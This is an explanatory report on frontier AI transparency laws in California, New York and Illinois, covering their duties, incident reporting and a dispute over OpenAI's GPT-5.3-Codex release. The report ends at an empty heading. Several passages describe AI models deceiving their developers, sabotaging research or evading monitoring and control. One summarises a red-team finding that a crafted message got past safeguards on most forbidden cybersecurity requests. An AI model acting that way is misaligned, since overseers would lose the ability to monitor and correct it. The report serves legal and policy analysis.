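# State transparency laws for frontier AI developers and the discretion of the officials who enforce them

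## The three state laws and the companies they cover

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI, the most powerful general-purpose artificial intelligence models. The laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state. The states passed them because the companies that train these models run most of the tests on them and see most of the failures, but until 2026 largely chose how much of that to disclose in the United States.

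In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that the major companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the gap with a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on public disclosure. The average score was 47% for the risks of their models, 31% for the measures they took against those risks, and 15% for the models' effects once in use.

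Even those scores, and much of the evidence that the danger was growing, rested on reports that the developers themselves had submitted. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic reported that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both statements come from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model. State officials had little other evidence of whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

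### From a veto to three statutes

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have required developers to be able to switch those models off, imposed duties on companies that supply computing power, and created a state board to oversee the field.

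Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size and ignored how people used them. He argued that it could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it would apply stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", but he wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

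To supply that basis, Newsom turned to three academics: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. The working group they led published its final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. Its central recommendation was an approach it called "trust but verify", in which the state relies on developers' knowledge of their own technology but makes sure outsiders can check their claims. To allow such checks, Bommasani and colleagues recommended third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting harmful events after a model's release. They pointed to the tobacco industry, where companies had suppressed research into the harms of their product, but said they did not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They also warned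 that disclosure alone often falls short of accountability.

Wiener then rewrote a bill already before the legislature, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes wrote in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law "moves us towards" the principles of their report. It seems to go only part of the way. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that duty before passage, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). For verification, the law relies mainly on protection for employees who report wrongdoing and the prospect of a lawsuit by the attorney general, so the attorney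 general's choices matter more than they would in a system with auditors.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That first text would have gone further than California's by barring the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after agreeing on changes with lawmakers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). She signed a follow-up bill with those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the first text and replaced it with one that follows SB 53 closely and does not bar risky releases. The RAISE Act takes effect on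 1 January 2027.

Illinois enacted the third law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most duties under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is titled, begin on 1 January 2027. Large developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a safety framework, and from that date they must also pay for the kind of yearly audit that California's legislators had dropped.

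CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison that runs through June 2026, concludes that the most demanding proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. It places bills in Massachusetts and Michigan at earlier stages and describes the Michigan bill as "not close to final approval". IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that legislators in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah also introduced bills on catastrophic risk in 2026. In October, however, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still named only California, New York and Illinois as states with enacted laws.

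### Why states, and what an attorney general does

A single American state can regulate a worldwide industry because each state has a general power to make laws for the health and safety of its residents. Congress can displace those laws with a federal statute, which is called preemption, but it has passed no statute on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Newsom argued in 2024 that a California-only approach might be warranted "especially absent federal action by Congress", and a year later his office presented SB 53 as filling a gap that the federal government had left. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker accused many in Washington of being captive to interests that profit from having no regulation, Capitol News Illinois reported. The Trump administration opposes state laws of this kind. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

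A state law can apply to companies well beyond the state. The RAISE Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in New York, and the California statute has no clause limiting it to models with a link to the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which would mean every major frontier developer in the world. This is a law firm's cautious reading for its clients, but a company that sells access to its models across the United States would find it hard to stay outside all three laws.

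The state attorney general enforces these laws in court. This official is the state's chief legal officer and is distinct from the federal Attorney General, who heads the US Department of Justice. Voters in California, New York and Illinois elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so the two can have different priorities. An attorney general can investigate a company and sue it in the state's name. If the state wins a case under one of these laws, the court can impose a civil penalty, which the company pays to the state. A civil penalty carries no prison sentence or criminal record, and it does not compensate anyone the company harmed. An injured person would have to sue separately under other law.

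### Which models and which companies

The three statutes define their scope in almost identical words. They start from the *foundation model*, an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general use, and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model is a *frontier model* if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. This rule leaves some hard cases for companies that build on one another's work.

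A *frontier developer* is a person, which legally includes a company, who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. The California and New York definitions include a developer who "intends to use" that much computing power, so a developer can qualify before its training run reaches the threshold. The Illinois definition also covers a developer who has begun training, but it does not include the language about intent.

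A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer whose annual gross revenues exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The figure includes revenue from any line of business and the revenues of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. The first RAISE text used a training cost above $100 million instead of a revenue test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended text uses California's revenue test.

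The remaining definition is the one on which most of the duties depend. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to harm on one of two scales: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or property damage and losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

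- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statutes exclude three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that a model outputs, if people could find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm from a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a loss of property.

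These limits exclude many harms. If an AI agent acting alone stole $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in one operation, the loss would meet the definition. If criminals used the same model to write a million scam messages that together cost victims $1.2 billion, it probably would not, because the losses come from many incidents and humans direct the work. The definition also excludes discrimination and environmental damage. The European Union's rules for AI models cover a broader range of harms, including, as CSIS notes, violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure.

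SB 53 thus kept the feature that Newsom had criticised in SB 1047, a test based on the scale of the model. The working group called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and said policymakers should be able to adapt them. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover models that are no longer at the frontier. The California Legislature also conceded in its findings that smaller models may become dangerous and may call for further legislation. An earlier version of the bill, according to CalMatters' bill history, would have authorised the attorney general to update the definition of the models covered. Under the enacted law, California's Department of Technology only recommends changes, every year from 1 January 2027, and the legislature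 decides, so officials have less discretion over who the law covers than they would have had under the earlier version.

### Three invented companies

Suppose Alder Labs has trained a model with 4 × 10^26 operations, and Alder and its parent company took in $3 billion last year. Alder is above both thresholds, so it is a large frontier developer and has the full set of duties, including writing, publishing and complying with a safety framework. The attorney general can seek civil penalties if Alder fails to meet these duties.

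Birch AI has used 2 × 10^26 operations, paid for by investors, and had revenues of $90 million. It is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a safety framework. In all three statutes, the clause that sets the civil penalty for breaching these duties names only large frontier developers, so an attorney general could not use that clause to fine Birch.

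Cedar Bank had revenues of $40 billion and has trained its own customer-service model with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold. It is therefore not a frontier developer, regardless of its revenue. Giving every employee access to Alder's model would not bring Cedar under the laws either, because the duties fall on the company that trained the model, not on its customers. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, argues that rules designed around the largest models still affect the small companies that build on them. They may, but only through the prices and terms that a supplier like Alder sets, because the statutes put no duty on those small companies.

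Cedar could still make Birch a large frontier developer, even if Birch trained nothing new, by buying a controlling stake in it. The bank's $40 billion in revenue would then count towards Birch's. A minority investment that gave Cedar no control would not change Birch's status.

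## What developers must publish, and the duty to keep to it

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework, which applies to all its frontier models and describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Of the invented companies, Alder Labs must publish both documents, and Birch AI must publish only a short form of the transparency report.

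### The frontier AI framework

The California Legislature defined a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The developer has to post it clearly and conspicuously on its website and describe in it how the company "approaches" ten subjects:

1. Incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's consensus best practices.
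2. Defining thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them. A developer may use several tiers.
3. Applying mitigations, the measures that reduce the risk, in light of those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.
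5. Using third parties to assess the risks and to check whether the mitigations work.
6. Revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how the company decides that it has changed a model enough to owe a new transparency report.
7. Securing the weights of unreleased models against tampering or theft by outsiders or staff. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.
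8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Running the company internally in a way that ensures people carry out these processes.
10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company has designated as its framework under SB 53, is an example of what developers publish. It cites standards such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Its thresholds divide skill at cyberattacks into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier may offer no more help than public sources do, while a model in the highest can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

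Most of the ten subjects are procedures, and none sets a maximum level of risk. A developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, so a company that rarely hires outside testers could arguably satisfy item 5 by saying so. Item 6 lets the company decide what counts as a substantial change to a model, and therefore when its next transparency report is due. Items 4 and 10 go further than the duties triggered by a release because they cover internal use, and a company can use a powerful model for its own research long before any customer sees it.

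New York's amended RAISE Act lists the same ten subjects, but the New York State Senate's text requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A New York official could therefore object that a framework California would accept is too general. The state office that will run the law may also consider adding publication duties through rulemaking. Illinois uses California's verb rather than "handles." Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, and a developer will probably post one framework for all three states. If so, that framework will have to be as detailed as New York requires from 2027.

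### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A model that only the company's own staff use therefore needs no transparency report, although the framework has to cover it.

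All frontier developers must publish the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must also publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, the extent to which third parties took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

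A developer can put all this in a system card, as the largest companies already did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a model that writes software, covers much more than the statute requires and includes results unfavourable to the company. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent about ten hours attacking the safeguards by hand and produced a single message that, with up to 200 tries, got past them on 78% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests. In a separate exercise on earlier models, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for messages that would defeat one layer of the safeguards on all six example requests, and found six such messages. OpenAI released the model after judging that it had sufficiently reduced the risk, partly because its monitoring could still catch people who got past the safeguards. SB 53 left that judgement to OpenAI and gives no official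 the power to stop a release because of the results in a transparency report.

Illinois will require the risk summaries to be machine-readable. The Illinois General Assembly set no later start date for transparency reports, so they appear to be due from 1 January 2027. The reports must summarise the framework's assessments, but the framework itself is not due until a year later.

### Changes, redactions and false statements

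A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It may also strengthen or weaken the framework at any other time. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could apparently weaken a safeguard, release a model under the weaker rule and not tell the public for up to a month. An official might argue that the developer must follow the version on its website until it posts a new one, but the law's text does not settle the point.

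Developers may redact either document when they publish it, but only as needed to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, which gives investigators time to ask for it.

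SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such a statement about whether they are implementing or complying with their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so a statement in an interview or a blog post could violate it, as could one that is literally true but misleading.

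The ban has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If Alder's chief executive told a newspaper that outside experts had tested a new model, sincerely believing it but without having asked anyone, the statement would be in good faith but perhaps not reasonable. The exception covers only statements, so a company that breaks its own framework through an honest mistake cannot rely on it, although the size of any penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

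### A safety standard that the company writes

None of these duties requires a developer to make a safe model. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that it intended "to create more transparency", and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. But the law goes beyond disclosure, because a large frontier developer must "comply with" its framework as well as write, implement and publish it. The penalty clause lists failure to comply as a violation, so the state can sue a developer for breaking its own framework even though the state sets no standard itself.

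A case under this clause would depend on whether the developer did what its framework promised. Suppose Alder's framework promises that two outside laboratories will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If Alder releases a model after only one has tested it, Alder has broken the law. A rival that used no outside laboratory probably has not broken the law if its framework promised outside testing only "where appropriate", even though its model had less outside testing than Alder's.

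Because developers must keep to what they publish, the law gives them a reason to promise little, or to write so loosely that nobody can show a breach. Precise promises can be hard to keep. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra in August 2026, after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI said that the stronger security it needed for testing and training its models had taken "substantial engineering work". A company that has written such a pause into its legal framework can no longer skip it when a competitor is about to release a model.

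However, companies were already drafting their policies loosely before SB 53, and the legal risk adds to that habit. OpenAI published the current version of its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025, when no state law required it. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post published soon afterwards, praised the policy's clearer structure but criticized its sections on safeguards for not specifying a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

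The clearest sign that it does add something is that OpenAI now has two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* contains some firm promises. If a model reaches the level OpenAI calls Critical, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. For cybersecurity, that level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, the one designated for SB 53, describes its top cybersecurity tier in almost the same words, but its table gives examples of what a model in each tier can do, while the older document's table lists required safeguards. On safeguards in general, the newer document says that OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and aims to reduce risks "to acceptable levels". OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds those levels, but it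 decides what is acceptable.

The split has an innocent explanation. OpenAI wrote the newer document to meet the European Union's rules as well as California's, and it describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the place for practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Both documents remain public, but an official who wants to enforce the promise to halt development would first have to argue about which one counts.

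One reply from defenders of the approach to the worry about weak promises is that a government could not have written a better standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for its own Critical level, so a legislature that fixed them in a statute that year would have been guessing. A company can also revise its framework as soon as it learns something. OpenAI calls its policy "a living document" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. This is a good argument against writing technical detail into law, but a weaker one for letting the company choose how demanding its promises are. Illinois, for example, left the content of frameworks to developers but still required outside auditors to check compliance.

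Another reply is that publicity will put pressure on companies. A framework has to cover all ten subjects, anyone can compare it with a competitor's, and a company that weakens it has to explain why within a month. Groups such as the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, already make such comparisons. Publicity probably does more to deter companies from weakening a framework than from writing a vague one, because a deleted promise gives journalists more to report than a promise that was vague from the start.

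The ban on false statements helps a little more. A company that commits to almost nothing in its framework cannot safely tell customers or legislators that it has strict safeguards if that would mislead them about how it manages catastrophic risk. Supporters saw the law as a critical first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If companies do respond by writing less, the most direct remedy so far is in New York, which requires detail and lets its office add publication duties.

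### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that the release violated the law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the case could become the first test of the statute. It is a good test of a developer's duty to follow its own framework because the two sides agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about how to read one row of a table.

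A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists, for each dangerous capability, the threshold, the risk that follows when a model crosses it, and the safeguards the company will then require. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. The safeguards required at that level for "large-scale internal deployment" include protections "against misalignment" that meet OpenAI's High standard. Misalignment here means that a model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

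The neighbouring column describes two risks. The first is that attackers could use the model to automate and scale up cyberattacks. The second is that a model that also has a "Long-range Autonomy capability" could bypass OpenAI's own controls, such as monitoring, and so undermine its ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack without human direction.

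The Midas Project argues that a High cybersecurity rating is enough to require misalignment safeguards before OpenAI uses a model widely inside the company. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating but did not appear to have the safeguards. OpenAI answered that they are necessary only when such a model also has long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the system card, it conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", explained what it had meant, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53 and similar laws.

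The table gives OpenAI some support. The safeguards are meant to address the risks listed beside them, and the only risk in that row that misalignment safeguards would address is the one that mentions autonomy. But the line that lists the safeguard does not make autonomy a condition. It does include a condition about large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI evidently put limits in that column when it wanted them. Elsewhere in the document, a separate entry for long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category. The cybersecurity line would add less to that requirement if it also depended on autonomy.

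*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written by an outside reader ten months before the dispute, gave much the same reading as the Midas Project. It listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the things that a High cybersecurity rating triggers, but added "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was less cautious, writing in February that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project's reading seems the more natural one, but a court would not be certain to adopt it.

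The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. The reply came months before the state sued OpenAI and did not indicate how the office interpreted the framework.

### What an official would have to prove

An official who brought the Midas Project's case would first have to show that the *Preparedness Framework* was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 on the day of the release. If the *Frontier Governance Framework* was already OpenAI's SB 53 framework, the company could argue that breaking a promise in the *Preparedness Framework* did not violate the law. The official could reply that the statute defines a framework by its content, whatever its title, and that OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices".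 OpenAI might then point out that the *Preparedness Framework* concerns harm on a far larger scale, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That answer looks weak, since measures to prevent thousands of deaths also help prevent the deaths of more than 50 people.

If the court adopted the Midas Project's reading of the table, much of the remaining evidence would come from OpenAI's system card. In it, the company wrote that it was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards", a phrase that The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* later cited against it. OpenAI also wrote that staff were using the model internally, under monitoring that checks activity only after the fact. It admitted that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal use, the document in which it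 shows that its safeguards work. The official would still need company records to prove that the internal use was "large-scale". OpenAI could argue that other measures, such as the way it trained the model, met the required standard. It could also argue that it had rated the model High only as a precaution and had never established that the model reached that level.

On OpenAI's reading, the official would have to prove all of this and also that GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre observed that it was still making new findings after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the tasks in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage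 attacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks without help.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes and the judgement of its internal experts. In a civil case the state normally has to prove its claim, so the lack of a good test would favour the company. OpenAI had given the model a High rating for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, yet for autonomy it treated the absence of evidence as enough to leave the safeguards out.

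SB 53 has no rule for choosing between two readings of a company's framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and applying that rule here would help the state. But a framework is not a contract, and a judge might give some weight to what OpenAI says it meant.

The official could also use the ban on false statements, though that would probably be harder. OpenAI's claim to have activated the associated safeguards could mislead someone who read only the introduction. But OpenAI disclosed the disagreement over the wording and the limits of its monitoring later in the same document, which would help it argue that it had acted in good faith and that its statements were reasonable.

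OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding a few words to the table before the release and publishing the change with a reason. SB 53 would have allowed this even if the company's internal safeguards had stayed the same. The Midas Project similarly argued that if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them first. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation embarrassing because the law only requires companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

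The safeguard came up again in July 2026 after a separate incident involving OpenAI's models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment.

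## What developers must report to the state and have audited

A developer's framework and transparency reports are public. Developers must also send state officials reports of critical safety incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models they use inside the company. Most of this information stays confidential. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, and Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. An attorney general cannot investigate an event that nobody outside the company knows about, so gaps in these requirements limit enforcement even before officials decide whether to act.

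### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature wrote a definition that New York and Illinois copied. A critical safety incident is any of four events:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
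- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Tampering with model weights and loss of control count as incidents only if someone is killed or injured, though one minor injury is enough. Harm from a catastrophic risk can be property damage alone, but the damage would presumably have to exceed $1 billion, the threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. Deception counts even if it causes no harm, so it is the only one of the four types of incident that officials can learn about before harm occurs.

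The definition leaves out some alarming events. If a foreign government copied the weights of Alder Labs' best model, Alder would not have to report it until somebody was hurt, even though it could no longer control who used the model. Alder also would not have to report it if one of its models escaped and did $900 million of damage to other companies' computers, without injuring anyone or deceiving Alder.

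Amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to events that "actually result in harm" in order to meet opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* criticised the change because companies no longer have to report stolen code unless physical harm follows. The criticism seems fair, because the legislature wanted reports so that the state could respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, and a thief might use a stolen model months later in ways that nobody traces back to the theft.

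The deception category depends heavily on the developer's own judgement. Suppose Alder tests a model's hacking skills and the model hides some of its actions from the monitoring system. The exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception arguably does not apply, because Alder designed this test to elicit hacking, but Alder might read the exclusion differently. The wording could matter in California's dealings with OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident of 2026.

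### Deadlines and recipients

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, whatever their revenue. The deadlines and recipients differ by state:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
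| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |

New York's two starting points can fall on different days. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that contains the amended RAISE Act, does not specify which one governs. A careful company would count from the earlier one, usually the reasonable belief. If the deadline ran from the later one, a company could postpone it by delaying its decision about what happened. California does not define "discovering", which leaves room for a similar argument.

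When a developer finds that a critical safety incident puts people in immediate danger of death or serious injury, all three states require it to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer must still file the ordinary report. In California, that report is due to Cal OES within 15 days even if the developer has already alerted law enforcement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

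An incident report can be short. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Illinois requires the first three in every report, and its official form must also include a question about internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report, but none of the statutes requires it to. New York's office may consider rules that require more information after an incident, so it could require such updates without new legislation.

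The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected even to the 15-day deadline. In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduced, they argued that a company may not know all the facts by then and should have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The short form and the option to amend address much of the first complaint, because a company can report what it knows and add the rest later. It is harder for a company to decide within 72 hours whether a model's odd behaviour shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

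Members of the public can report incidents too. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* web page of Cal OES's cybersecurity centre links to a portal where they and developers can file reports confidentially. Officials in each state must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

Illinois is the only state where every report goes directly to the official who can sue. California does not require Cal OES to forward reports to the attorney general, although Cal OES may send them to "appropriate state agencies". New York's office must at least consider forwarding the reports it receives. In either state, the attorney general may therefore have to wait for another agency to forward a report before deciding whether to sue.

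All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests, which let anyone ask a government body for its documents. The California Legislature reasoned that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption covers requests for the report itself and does not appear to stop a developer from describing the incident publicly or an attorney general from describing it in a lawsuit.

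The agencies in California and New York may let developers satisfy the state's reporting duty by following a designated federal rule that is at least as strict, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

### Risks from models used inside the company

Large frontier developers must also send each state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The Assembly committee considered these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may appear well before a model is released, when no transparency report is due yet.

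A developer in California can set another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing, so Alder could perhaps report every six months. In New York and Illinois, the state agency must agree to a different schedule. None of the statutes specifies how thorough an assessment must be, so a company that assesses little will have little to summarise, although its framework must explain how it assesses the risks of internal use.

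An earlier version of SB 53 would have made this information public. Senator Wiener told a committee hearing in September 2025 that companies would instead send it confidentially to Cal OES, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The business groups still called the three-month schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries. Their concern about theft is reasonable because one office will hold the risk findings of every major developer. All three states exempt the summaries from public records requests and tell officials to restrict access to them.

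### Employees who report dangers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Nor may it use a contract or company policy to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger can come from any of the company's foundation models, including those below the computing threshold.

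An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses.

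The protection does not cover many people who might see a problem. Late amendments removed contractors. The Assembly committee pointed out that this leaves outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) with no protection under the bill. The list of recipients omits journalists and Cal OES, the agency that receives incident reports.

The San Francisco Public Press's word "illusion" nevertheless seems too strong. Employees outside the safety team can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, so the general law now covers reports of broken safety promises. It does not clearly cover reports of dangers that violate no law. The business groups argued that existing law was enough and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective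 for employees to know when they are protected.

Illinois copied most of these rules and also lets employees report to its emergency agency. But it left out California's provisions on proof and legal fees. Its penalty clause does not mention retaliation, and its statute creates no private right to sue. An employee there would probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act.

New York's law has no whistleblower section. Legislators removed one before passing the first version in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor, said the state's labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in question, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*.

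### Registration and fees in New York

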